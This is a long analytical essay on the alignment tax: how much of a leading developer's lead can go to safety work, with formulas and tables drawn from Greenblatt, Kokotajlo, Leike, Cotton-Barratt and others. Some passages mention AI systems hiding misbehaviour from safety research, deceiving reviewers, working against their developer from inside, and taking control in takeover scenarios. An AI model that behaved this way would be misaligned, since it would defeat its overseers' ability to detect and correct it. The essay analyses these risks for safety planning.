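Kokotajlo is similarly doubtful about short pauses. In 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Rodriguez and Cox report that he thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. He also thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continues. He expects progress to be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex for people to understand. A well-managed pause would help with the speed, but a few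 months might not be enough to deal with the unfamiliarity and complexity.

The argument for the plan is therefore that using a lead carefully may be better than not using it, even if the company will probably fail. This is reasonable if the alternative is that a careless rival builds powerful AI first. It is weaker if a company can do more good by leaving the race, a possibility that Greenblatt and Larsen take seriously.

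They call this option "self immolation". The company would stop improving its AI, let others overtake it and put all its resources into safety research for whoever carried out the handoff. It could delay for much longer because it would no longer be trying to finish first, and its sacrifice would show governments that it was seriously worried. Competitors might not use its research properly, though the authors warn that companies have a selfish reason to believe this. They find it quite plausible that people will later see dropping out as the obviously right choice, but they think a company is unlikely to do it because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

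Some projects would take far longer than the whole lead. One alternative to the handoff is whole brain emulation, which would run a copy of a human mind on a computer so that people could work at AI speed. This would take three to five years of massive effort after AI had become quite powerful, according to the roadmap's very uncertain estimate. It would be very hard in Plan B and almost hopeless in Plan C.

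### When the leader won't spend its lead

All of this assumes that the leading company wants to use its lead for safety work. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at Redwood Research, worried that much of the planning in AI safety relied too heavily on a responsible developer with a substantial lead. He described a scenario, close to what became Plan D, in which ten employees are deeply concerned about misalignment but their company is not.

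These ten people can't order a pause. They have only enough influence to make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Their safety measures must use few resources and not make anyone else's job harder, or the company will remove the measures. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power.

At that rate, the ten employees would need about eleven years to use as much computing power as the whole company uses in four months. A responsible leader that devoted all its computers to safety during a four-month pause would therefore give safety work far more computing power than the ten employees could get while the race continued.

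Even 3% may be too generous. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, Rohin Shah started from 1%, since ten people would be about 1% of a company with a thousand researchers. He lowered his estimate to perhaps 0.3% because their work would need less computing power than other teams' and the company would value it less. Another commenter defended the higher figure, arguing that some of the team's requests would be obviously reasonable. Shah thought a team could do useful work with 0.3%. His bigger objection was that, in his experience, almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected.

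Shlegeris thinks it quite plausible that a clear leader in AI would be as irresponsible as this company. If so, he suggests, more careful companies behind it should perhaps focus on safety research that the leader could adopt, rather than on making their own products less risky. The amount of safety work would then depend less on how far ahead the leader was than on what ten people could persuade it to accept.

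### Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads

Anthropic has written a version of the budgeting idea into its rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that the company's original safety policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its AI reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones would no longer be in a position to study how to make it safe.

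The new promise applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

The wording doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has one. It admits that it often won't have enough information to tell. The promise applies only when there is clear evidence, so Anthropic could continue if it were uncertain about its rivals.

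In some ways this resembles Greenblatt and Larsen's budget. The February policy counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. By July 2026, Anthropic had changed this definition so that a model could qualify by replacing the company's entire research staff at up to five times the cost. That is fairly close to the level at which the roadmap's pause begins. Since the promise ends once Anthropic's lead is no longer significant, the company would probably still have a small lead when it resumed work. But it has not promised to save its lead for the pause or to keep a particular amount for afterward.

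Anthropic could also delay for reasons other than having a lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk, it promises to delay until its own protections are at least as good. In April 2026 it also clarified that it might pause in other circumstances, and the July version adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. That allows it to accept a delay longer than its lead but doesn't commit it to one.

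## The view that there are several safety costs and a lead covers only some

An aligned system can take longer to develop than an unaligned one, cost more to build or run, or do some jobs worse. Greenblatt and Larsen budget for safety in months, which accounts only for the delay, and it isn't obvious that a six-month lead helps with the other problems. Several writers on AI safety have therefore divided the alignment tax into separate parts. They think which part matters most depends on the kind of race the developer is in.

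### Performance, cost and date

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three ways a system can be competitive. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its competitors, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and operate, and date-competitive if developers can create it before its competitors or not much later. Each is a matter of degree, and most contests reward all three to some extent.

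Kokotajlo sketched three possible futures to show how much the mixture can vary, though he didn't claim they were the most likely. In "FOOM", an AI system becomes capable enough to start improving very rapidly and getting much cheaper, all within one company. Whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage, so the race depends mostly on who finishes first. A project that takes 100 days longer to build its system will lose, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price.

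In "Gradual Economic Takeover", billions of AI agents come to dominate the world economy over several decades, and nobody holds most of the power. The designs that offer the best combination of performance and cost are the most successful and shape the future. Arriving late mostly doesn't matter. In "Final Conflict", several powerful factions scheme against one another for almost a decade, and the one with the most capable AI advisers wins, even if they are expensive.

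A lead helps a great deal in the sudden takeoff. A developer with a six-month lead could be delayed by a hundred days and still finish first, so Kokotajlo's example applies to projects that would otherwise finish at about the same time. The same lead would help very little in the gradual takeover. If the leader's aligned system costs 20% more to run than its rivals' systems, the leader can keep losing customers for decades after its lead is gone.

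A safety method can also suit one race and not another. Kokotajlo thought that training AI to have human values would probably be slow to get right, but would then add little to the cost of the best existing systems and barely reduce their performance. That would suit the gradual takeover. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), developers train AI to imitate people and then scale it up in a way meant to keep it aligned. He expected IDA to be ready fairly soon but to be more expensive and less capable. These drawbacks might not matter in a sudden takeoff, because the system would still be good enough to start the rapid improvement, and the first project to get that far could probably attract enough investment to cover the extra cost. A third method, training AI to avoid having large effects on the world, might do well in the ordinary economy but badly in the Final Conflict, where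 an adviser that has no effect is useless.

Kokotajlo called these judgments "mere hot takes", and readers challenged the one about IDA. In the comments on *Three kinds of competitiveness*, someone another participant calls Paul, presumably Paul Christiano, replied that IDA aims to come within about 10% of its competitors on both cost and performance. He said nobody knew whether this was possible, and that the best existing version was neither competitive nor able to stay aligned as it grew more powerful. Kokotajlo's categories seem more useful than the scores he gave within them.

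Kokotajlo also worried that unaligned AI would have a lasting advantage if it was willing to cut ethical corners that aligned AI wouldn't. In a long contest over cost and performance, even small savings of this kind could decide who wins. A contest decided entirely by who finishes first is dangerous too, because aligning a system takes time. He suggested perhaps hoping for something in between, where being early helps but a moderate delay doesn't decide the outcome. In a later comment, he pointed out that developers' choices affect this. If only a few projects are close to building powerful AI and all are fairly responsible, they might wait for a safer design even though a riskier one could be ready sooner.

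### The cost of building a system and the cost of using it

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, used two categories and defined one of them in terms of a lead. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out "without completely throwing away that lead". It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. The training condition is slightly stricter than the simple test D ≤ L, which a developer passes even if it uses up its whole lead.

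Imitative amplification, one of Hubinger's proposals, shows why the distinction matters. A developer trains a model to copy the answers of a person who can consult the model, then repeats the process with the improved version. An overseer inspects each new version for signs of deception. If the models are so hard to understand that they almost never pass, training might use up the developer's lead. The finished system could also be too weak, because it can only approach what a large number of people could work out by consulting one another, and some hard problems may need flashes of insight that people can't reproduce this way. A longer lead would give the developer more time to get a model through inspection, but it wouldn't remove this limit on what the system can do.

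In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike separates performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. A performance tax is any loss in performance compared with the unaligned baseline. Development taxes include researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. Kokotajlo later added a note to his own essay saying he somewhat preferred Leike's version.

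The three divisions overlap as follows:

| What is worse about the aligned system | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives later | Date | Training | Time to deployment |
| It costs more to build | Cost | Training | Development |
| It costs more to run | Cost | Unclear | Performance |
| It does some tasks less well | Performance | Performance | Performance |

People who hold this view differ most over running costs. Kokotajlo expected these to matter much less for control of the future than the cost of creating a system. One reader of AI Impacts' *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* disagreed, arguing that a developer can tolerate a high building cost more easily than a high running cost. The reader's example was a method that needs people to keep approving the AI's actions long after deployment. Each could be right about a different kind of race. If a sudden takeoff decides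 everything within weeks, the winner may never have to worry about running costs, whereas in a gradual takeover it would have to pay them for decades.

### Leike's arithmetic

A drop in a test score is hard to compare with a financial cost. Leike suggests measuring the performance tax as the percentage of extra computing power the aligned model needs, while in use, to do as well as the unaligned one.

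A developer can use the extra computing power to have the model produce several answers and keep the best. If the aligned model always has to produce two answers where the baseline needs one, it uses twice as much computing power, which is a 100% tax.

Leike's second example is a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. He multiplies four by 10% to get a tax of 40%, but this seems to be a slip, because it counts the one answer per task that the baseline would have produced anyway. On 100 tasks, the aligned model produces one answer on 90 and four on the other 10, for a total of 130. The baseline produces 100, so the tax is 30%. Leike's method here would also make the tax for always producing two answers 200%, rather than the 100% he gives.

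More generally, if a share p of tasks needs n answers each and the rest need one, the tax is

p × (n − 1).

This measure works only if extra computing power can make up for the loss. If alignment training has left a model completely unable to do a task, the best of four answers may be no better than the first.

### Why 10% can be too much and tenfold can be acceptable

Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to its models. If several companies have similar models, customers will move to whichever does their task best for the price. Businesses that connect their own software to a model can switch particularly easily, so a company that is 10% more expensive could lose many of them in the long run.

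Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI system that makes images from written descriptions. Its safety restrictions at launch also got in the way of some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. He admits that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

He is much less worried about AI systems that do alignment research. A company doesn't have to sell their work against a cheaper competitor's, and he thinks developers should share progress on alignment freely. The total cost is what matters. Suppose that, before any tax, the computing power for this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model. A 1,000% tax would add ten times that amount, bringing the cost to 11%, which a company could still afford.

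Let w be the cost of the research before the tax, as a share of the model's cost, and let τ be the tax written as a multiple, so that 1,000% is 10. The cost after the tax is

w × (1 + τ).

Leike says that a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. For a hundredfold tax, alignment research would have to start as a smaller share of the model's development cost. At 1%, the tax would make the research slightly more expensive than developing the model itself, while at 0.1% the research would cost about 10% as much as development.

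The example also assumes that the tax doesn't rise much from one generation of AI to the next. If it started at 1,000% and doubled with each generation, the share would rise from 11% to 21%, then 41%, then 81%. A company could manage the first two generations but be in serious trouble by the fourth.

Leike also considers the possibility that researchers only have to find one method that keeps working however capable AI becomes. Their work then has a single total cost, and its success depends on whether people can raise that much money in time. If the research would cost $1 billion without the tax, a 1,000% tax would bring the total to $11 billion. That wouldn't stop the project if people could raise $100 billion, but it would if they could raise only $5 billion. As long as people can raise the full amount in time, the tax makes the project more expensive without affecting whether it succeeds.

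Leike thinks delay matters even here. If alignment research falls behind AI capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he expects to be very hard to coordinate. He would therefore accept a large performance tax for automated alignment research to start early and finish sooner.

### What a lead can buy

A delay uses up a lead directly, but development work mainly takes money. Leike roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost didn't depend on the size of the model, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have been a smaller share of the total. A company with enough money can hire more people to rate answers at the same time, but being six months ahead does little to help if it can't afford the work.

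Money and time are partly linked, though. A lead may make it easier to raise money. And if a company already uses every chip it can get, alignment work would take computers away from training the next model, so the development cost would also slow the company down. A company with spare computers wouldn't have this problem.

A slowdown of this kind is a recurring cost. Suppose that safety work takes away a fraction f of the leader's pace, while its rival carries on as before. Each month the leader makes only 1 − f months of progress, so its lead shrinks by f months. The lead runs out after

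L/f months.

A six-month lead would last 60 months at a 10% slowdown and 12 months at a 50% slowdown. The table shows how long other leads would last, including the two-month and nine-month leads at the ends of Greenblatt's range.

| Lead | 5% slower | 10% slower | 25% slower | 50% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 40 months | 20 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 120 months | 60 months | 24 months | 12 months |
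| 9 months | 180 months | 90 months | 36 months | 18 months |

These percentages are reductions in speed, so a leader slowed by 50% takes twice as long to do the same work, not 50% longer.

A small ongoing slowdown can therefore use less of a lead than a moderate pause. If a company expects its most important decisions to come within a year, a 10% slowdown uses only 1.2 months of its lead by then, while a four-month pause uses four. Over ten years, the same slowdown would use a whole year, which is more than any of the leads in the table. If a company with a lead of L months pauses for D months and then runs slower by a fraction f, it stays ahead for another (L − D)/f months. For example, a company with a six-month lead that pauses for four months and then runs 10% slower stays ahead for another 20 months.

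The formula assumes that the slowdown is permanent and constant, but a company could drop a time-consuming precaution when its rival gets close, or find a quicker one.

### Turning a performance cost into months

It may be possible to express a performance cost as a delay, even though it doesn't delay the system itself. AI gets cheaper over time, so if safety doubles the cost of doing a job, the aligned system will eventually cost what the unaligned one costs today. The wait measures how far behind the aligned system is.

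Suppose that safety multiplies the cost of a given level of performance by k, and that this cost falls by a factor of G each year. After t years, the aligned system costs k/G^t times as much as the unaligned one does now. The two are equal when G^t = k, so the equivalent delay is

12 × ln k / ln G months,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) may give the best available estimate of G. It combines published benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate what it cost to run each model on a whole test. This is better than comparing the price of a fixed amount of text, because newer models often write much more before they answer. For models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year.

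At those rates, a doubling of cost (k = 2) equals a delay of about 5.2 months if G is 5, and 3.6 months if G is 10. If a rival's technology is L months behind, the leader's aligned system costs no more than the rival's unaligned one as long as the equivalent delay is no longer than L. On these figures, which are only illustrative, a six-month lead would cover a doubling of cost.

That may be too generous. Some of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips and from companies cutting their profit margins, and cheaper chips help a rival too. Only better techniques that the rival doesn't yet have can put the leader ahead. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate progress in techniques by looking at models that anyone can download and run, which leave less room for high profits, and by removing the effect of cheaper hardware. They estimated that better techniques cut costs about threefold a year.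 With G at 3, a doubling of cost is equivalent to 7.6 months, longer than a six-month lead.

| Cost multiple | Example | G = 3 | G = 5 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Leike's 10% tax | 1.0 months | 0.7 months | 0.5 months |
| 1.3 | Four answers on a tenth of tasks | 2.9 months | 2.0 months | 1.4 months |
| 2 | Two answers on every task | 7.6 months | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 11 | A 1,000% tax | 26.2 months | 17.9 months | 12.5 months |

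The range of five to ten is also very uncertain. The central estimates were 5.3 for GPQA-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning, 11.7 for competition mathematics problems, and 4.7 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. The SWE-bench estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32. The data are therefore consistent with prices having risen, in which case the aligned system would never catch up by waiting.

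Prices also fell much faster for some levels of performance than for others. On GPQA-Diamond, they fell by a factor of 31 a year for models in the highest range of scores, but only 1.7 for those in the lowest. At those rates, falling prices would offset the same doubling of cost in about two and a half months in the highest range and almost sixteen months in the lowest.

A more recent paper, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), estimates the price of completing a task from April 2025 onward, but its results can't show whether that price rose or fell. This is mainly because the number of words and word fragments each model produces was measured only in July or August 2026, and the calculation applies that number to every earlier month. The results don't refute the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, but they don't support using a precise value of G either.

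### Where the conversion fails

The conversion doesn't work for refused tasks, because it assumes that someone can pay more to get the missing performance back. If an image generator won't draw something that a customer legitimately needs, running it ten times as long won't help, and the customer has no reason to come back when the generator gets cheaper. The loss ends when the company changes the restriction, regardless of G.

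Lost trust can similarly do damage that lasts longer than the equivalent delay, because customers who have switched to a competitor may stay there after the aligned system has caught up. But a company that skips safety work to save money may also lose customers. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* suggests that YouTube, Microsoft and Amazon probably wish they had taken more precautions with AI systems that later embarrassed them, if only to avoid the bad publicity.

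Thresholds are a further problem. Kokotajlo's sudden takeoff depends on whether a system is good enough to begin improving itself rapidly. A large performance loss makes little difference if the aligned system is still just above that level, but a tiny loss could decide the outcome if it leaves the system just below, so a single rate of exchange can't describe both cases.

Buying more computers may not make up for an AI's slowness. If slowness were simply a higher cost, Bostrom's safe AI that runs a hundred times slower would be 24 to 34 months behind for G between 5 and 10. But a hundred times as many computers might only let the company run a hundred slow systems at once. Those systems could divide up many separate tasks, but they still couldn't answer an urgent question in time.

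The value of better performance relative to lower price also depends on the contest. In the comments on *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo suggested that a system twice as intelligent might be equivalent to one at a quarter of the price in the gradual takeover, and to one at a hundredth of the price in the Final Conflict. With G between 5 and 10 in the formula, that gap in intelligence would be worth about 7 to 10 months in the gradual takeover and 24 to 34 months in the Final Conflict. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer needs to know what kind of race it is in before it can choose k.

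### Whether a rough common unit is enough

Christiano, if he is the Paul of that discussion, prefers a single measure. He argued that because people can usually trade performance for cost, it is simpler to describe a system as "competitive with X% overhead". He thought there were few exceptions. Even with nuclear weapons, someone could ask how much more it would cost to do the same damage with ordinary explosives.

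He recommended making these comparisons in small steps, such as between one technology and another that is 10% cheaper. A thousandfold difference in cost is about 66 of these steps, and it is hard to imagine what an old technology would look like with a thousand times more money behind it. This sensible limit suggests that the conversion into months is more reliable for a 10% or 30% tax than for Leike's 1,000%. Kokotajlo agreed that a single measure might work in most cases, but thought AI was likely enough to be an exception that the categories should be kept separate.

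The precise rate hardly matters for many planning decisions. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, uses computing power as the common unit. Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he equates to a lead of one to two years. He estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round perhaps another 1%. With both increases, the American advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

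At his exchange rate, a 2% cost is equivalent to a delay of three to six days. Even if that estimate were five times too low, the delay would be a small part of a lead of one to two years. Alexander also considers that he might be underestimating the cost by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such rules. Ten successive increases of 10% would multiply the cost by about 2.6, equivalent to a delay of five to ten months. This rough conversion is enough to show that the 2% cost is minor and the 2.6-fold increase is serious, but it can't settle close cases. For example, whether a six-month lead covers a doubling of cost depends on whether G is 3 or 5.

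The more serious objection is that such a calculation may leave out the largest cost. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that a company can't keep safety work separate from its other work. People have to coordinate with the safety staff, wait for their approval and change their plans, so every round of development takes longer. The essay gives the example of Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, and argues that it slows the business by much more than that. The essay doesn't measure the slowdown, and it accepts that Facebook presumably thinks the department is worth having.

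Alexander's estimate partly allows for this. He first put safety testing at a tenth of 1% of training costs, then raised the figure to 1% after people at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay. But he still treated it as an addition to the price of each model, whereas the kind of friction Strange Loop Canon describes would keep slowing developers down. If it slowed American developers by 10%, a national lead of one to two years would last ten to twenty years. At that rate, a company two months ahead of its nearest rival would lose its lead in 20 months, even if safety had added only 1% to its recorded costs.

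## The view that the cost changes as AI becomes more capable

Safety work may slow a company by 10% this year and by 2%, or 60%, in three years. The company's AI systems will be more capable by then, and they may need a very different amount of work to keep safe.

People in AI safety sometimes describe alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all, and sometimes as a safety tax that developers must keep paying indefinitely. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about AI strategy, combined both ideas in *Safety tax functions* (2024), which models the tax as depending on how powerful the technology is. On this view, a leading developer may be able to do the necessary safety work at almost every stage of development and still fail at the stage where the tax is highest.

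### Problems solved once and problems that keep growing

The safety tax is the ratio S/C, where C is the total investment so far in making a technology more capable and S is the total investment in safety that the technology needs at that point. Cotton-Barratt measures both in the same units, such as dollars or months of researchers' time.

He calls some problems "once-and-done". For example, builders can deal with the danger of fire with fire-resistant materials, which also work for much larger buildings. Once such a problem is solved, S stops rising however large C becomes. Other problems are ongoing. New computer systems give attackers new ways in, so defenders have to keep working and S keeps rising with C.

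Most problems are a bit of both. Error-correcting codes fix garbled signals but make every transmission slightly less efficient. Computer security is never finished, but individual weaknesses often have a clean fix. The table uses invented figures to show how the tax might change in each case.

| Safety problem | Tax at C = 100 | Tax at C = 1,000 | Tax at C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved once: S = 50 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
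| Ongoing: S = C/10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both: S = 50 + C/100 | 51% | 6% | 1.5% |

In the last row, total safety work grows from 51 units to 60 and then 150, but the tax falls because capability investment grows faster.

Cotton-Barratt plots such curves on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Ordinary axes make it hard to show the early and late years of a technology together, since investment may differ by orders of magnitude. He also worried that his first diagrams made taxes near 100% look normal. On logarithmic axes, every constant tax is a straight line at 45 degrees, because

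log S = log C + log(S/C).

A developer that always spends 10% as much on safety as on capability stays safe as long as the curve for S is below the 10% line. Cotton-Barratt puts the tax itself on the vertical axis in his final version, which makes these diagonal lines horizontal.

### The peak and what it takes to get past it

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to rise to a peak and then fall to a steady level. A technology too weak to do much harm needs hardly any safety work, and a fully mature one needs only routine precautions because people have nothing important left to discover about it. In between, developers have to take precautions and also do the research to find out which ones work. He allows for several peaks, or for no peak above the final level if researchers finish the safety work before they finish making the technology efficient.

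He picks out four features of the curve that affect how hard it is for developers to keep up, and guesses that they matter in this order:

- the height of the peak, which is the highest ratio of safety to capability investment that developers ever need
- its suddenness, or how quickly the required tax rises
- its duration, since people may accept a large sacrifice more readily if it is brief
- the long-run level, which competition will test for as long as people use the technology

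Developers should have a fairly easy time if the alignment tax peaks at only 0.1%, but they will need very serious coordination if they have to invest 1,000 times as much in safety as in capability.

A small example shows how the peak can matter more than the long-run level. Suppose that a developer has invested 100 units in capability and 10 in safety, and that a system this capable needs 50 units of safety work. The developer can fund 10 units of work a month. If s is its safety investment so far and m is its monthly budget, the delay is

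D = (S − s)/m = (50 − 10)/10 = 4 months.

This assumes the developer spends its whole budget on safety. If it spent half on capability, it would still be 20 units short after four months, and by then its improved system might need more than 50.

A developer with a six-month lead can absorb the delay and still be two months ahead. With a two-month lead, it has done only 30 of the 50 units of safety work when its rival catches up. Yet if the 50 units solve the problem for good, as in the first row of the table, the tax in both cases falls to 5% by the time C reaches 1,000. A developer that planned around this figure and devoted 5% to safety from the start would have had only 5 units of safety work when it needed 50.

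A real company might struggle to move all its work to safety at once, because capability researchers may not know how to do safety research. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 people were working full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many by 2025, but safety research is still a small fraction of AI research. A sudden peak in the alignment tax would therefore be harder to handle than the example suggests.

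The average cost of safety can also stay low even if a few tasks become far more expensive. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, an essay on the EA Forum, suggests using expensive, carefully checked AI agents only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If safety makes 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much, the total cost rises by 0.1% × 99, or about 10%. But the company has to recognize the dangerous tasks beforehand, and if 5% of actions needed the same treatment, its total cost would be almost six times as high.

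### Different tolerances for risk

Since no system is perfectly safe, Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with a set of contours. Each contour shows the safety investment needed to keep risk within a certain limit as capability grows. Someone who knows how much developers will agree to invest in safety can also use the contours to read off the remaining risk.

Suppose the 50 units in the example would reduce the risk of catastrophe to 10%, and 110 units would reduce it to 1%. Starting from 10 units, the developer needs four months to reach the 10% contour and ten months to reach the 1% contour. With a six-month lead, it can reach only the 10% contour. If 60 units were enough for the 1% contour, getting there would take five months, so the developer could reach either contour within its lead.

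The contours are close together when people understand a danger well and mostly need backups against accidents, and far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is, which Cotton-Barratt thinks may be true of AI safety. Working on the problem may show how hard it is and bring the contours together, or it may leave people just as uncertain. In that case, a leader could finish its planned four-month pause without knowing which contour it had reached.

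### How automated research changes the tax

In a follow-up a few days later, Cotton-Barratt argued that AI differs from other dangerous technologies because it can change its own alignment tax. AI might help people do research and sign treaties, which better solar panels don't. He expects AI to eventually do most research on capability and safety. The tax rises if developers get good at automating capability research first, and falls if they get good at automating safety research first. AI could also help companies and governments coordinate so that they could bear a higher tax, but only if that help arrived before the tax peaked.

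Let a be the factor by which AI speeds up capability research, and b the factor by which it speeds up safety research. Suppose that without AI, developers would need to spend a share q as much on safety as on capability. With AI, they need to spend

q × a/b.

If q is 10% and the speedups a and b are 10 and 2, the tax rises to 50%. If a is 2 and b is 10, it falls to 2%. One estimate in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is that b equals a^0.6, so the tax would grow by a factor of a^0.4. A 10% tax would then become about 16% when a is 3 and about 30% when a is 15.

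The same ratio affects what a lead can cover. Automation shortens a safety pause from D months to D/b, but a rival using similar AI can close a lead of L months in L/a. The leader can therefore afford the pause only if

D × a/b ≤ L.

If AI makes the rival's capability research 10 times faster (a = 10) and the leader's safety work twice as fast (b = 2), a pause that would have taken four months without AI uses as much of the original lead as a 20-month pause would have used without it. If the speedups are reversed, the pause uses less than one month of the lead. AI makes the leader's safety work faster in both cases, but the pause uses more of the lead than it would have without AI whenever the rival's capability research speeds up more than the safety work does.

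### Which kind of research AI can speed up more

There isn't much data on this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide misbehavior. It also notes that nobody has established whether AI helps safety teams more or less than other teams, and recommends that companies start tracking the difference.

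In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain more fully why safety might fall behind. A capability researcher can train a model, score it on a test, change the training and try again. An alignment researcher can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm just to see what happens, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much these reveal about the real danger.

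People are often bad at such judgments and can't easily check them. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI trained to win the approval of human reviewers will make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. They expect checking to get harder as AI produces more complex research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* adds that alignment researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, so a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

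The best evidence on the other side comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to get around safety rules. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried had about half an hour of training on one chip. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

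Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 experienced human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, the price difference suggests that AI could make this kind of safety work much cheaper.

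But somebody else had already written the tests. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Cotton-Barratt distinguishes between running alignment experiments, doing the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and directly making a particular system more aligned. He thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for current AI. He counts designing tests as conceptual work, because it is often the hardest part of an experiment and may be automated separately.

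For this reason, safety research could progress more slowly than capability research even if AI is excellent at most of it. Suppose that 30 of the 40 missing units in the example are experiments and 10 are conceptual work. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast but doesn't help with the conceptual work, the job takes as long as 13 units used to take, so b is only about 3. If all capability research becomes ten times as fast, the tax more than triples.

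### Why the peak might come at moderate superintelligence

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks systems about as good as people at research and strategic planning would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to gain independent power, and running a secret AI laboratory would take too much computing power and organization to hide easily. A system working against its developer from inside a leading company would have to hide from people who were looking for it and could shut it down.

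He expects the tax to have fallen by the time AI is strongly superintelligent. Developers will have had a lot of practice with earlier systems, and slightly weaker superintelligences may have worked out much of the theory. He thinks people could in principle build minds that reliably think in safe ways and need little supervision. People should also understand the dangers better by then, which would make it easier for developers to agree on expensive precautions.

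The middle period is also when automation is likely to be most uneven. Before it, progress in automating different fields happens at human speed, so no field can get too far ahead. After it, AI can do every kind of research well, and people can choose how to divide computing power among them. In between, AI may be superhuman at some research and still poor at the rest. Cotton-Barratt admits that safety research could get ahead, but he thinks capability research is easier to automate early because it has better measures of success and probably needs less philosophical judgment.

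He isn't very confident in any of this and offered it partly to get others to say where they thought the peak was. A new kind of AI could also make some of the accumulated safety practice obsolete, just when his argument relies on that practice to lower the tax.

### The case that serious danger comes earlier

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, describes a possible "sweet spot" when AI can greatly improve people's ability to deal with alignment but can't yet take control from them. A company would want to spend as much time as possible in this stage. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether the stage will exist, or whether AI will improve so quickly that developers pass straight through it. He adds that AI might be able to take control before it can help much with safety. Developers would then need most of the safety work done before they had AI capable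 of doing it.

Research could also speed up well before AI can do all of it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, criticizes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility. If capability research speeds up first, the ratio a/b could become large while AI systems are still close to human level.

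Cotton-Barratt's case for a low early tax also depends on companies watching their own systems closely. A careful leader may do this, but it is much less likely at a company like the one Shlegeris imagined, where ten worried employees have to ask for permission. Cotton-Barratt's peak also concerns existential risk. A system too weak to take over the world could still help someone make a weapon or attack important computer networks, and preventing that takes money and time too.

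### Saving months for the peak

If the peak comes late, a leader can run short of time by being careful too early. Suppose it starts with a six-month lead and spends three months on precautions for a fairly weak system. If none of that work applies to later systems, it reaches the peak with three months left and a four-month job to do. If all of it applies, the leader has lost no time, because only one month of the job remains. How much time to spend on precautions now therefore depends on which safety work will still be useful at the peak, as well as on how dangerous the present system is.

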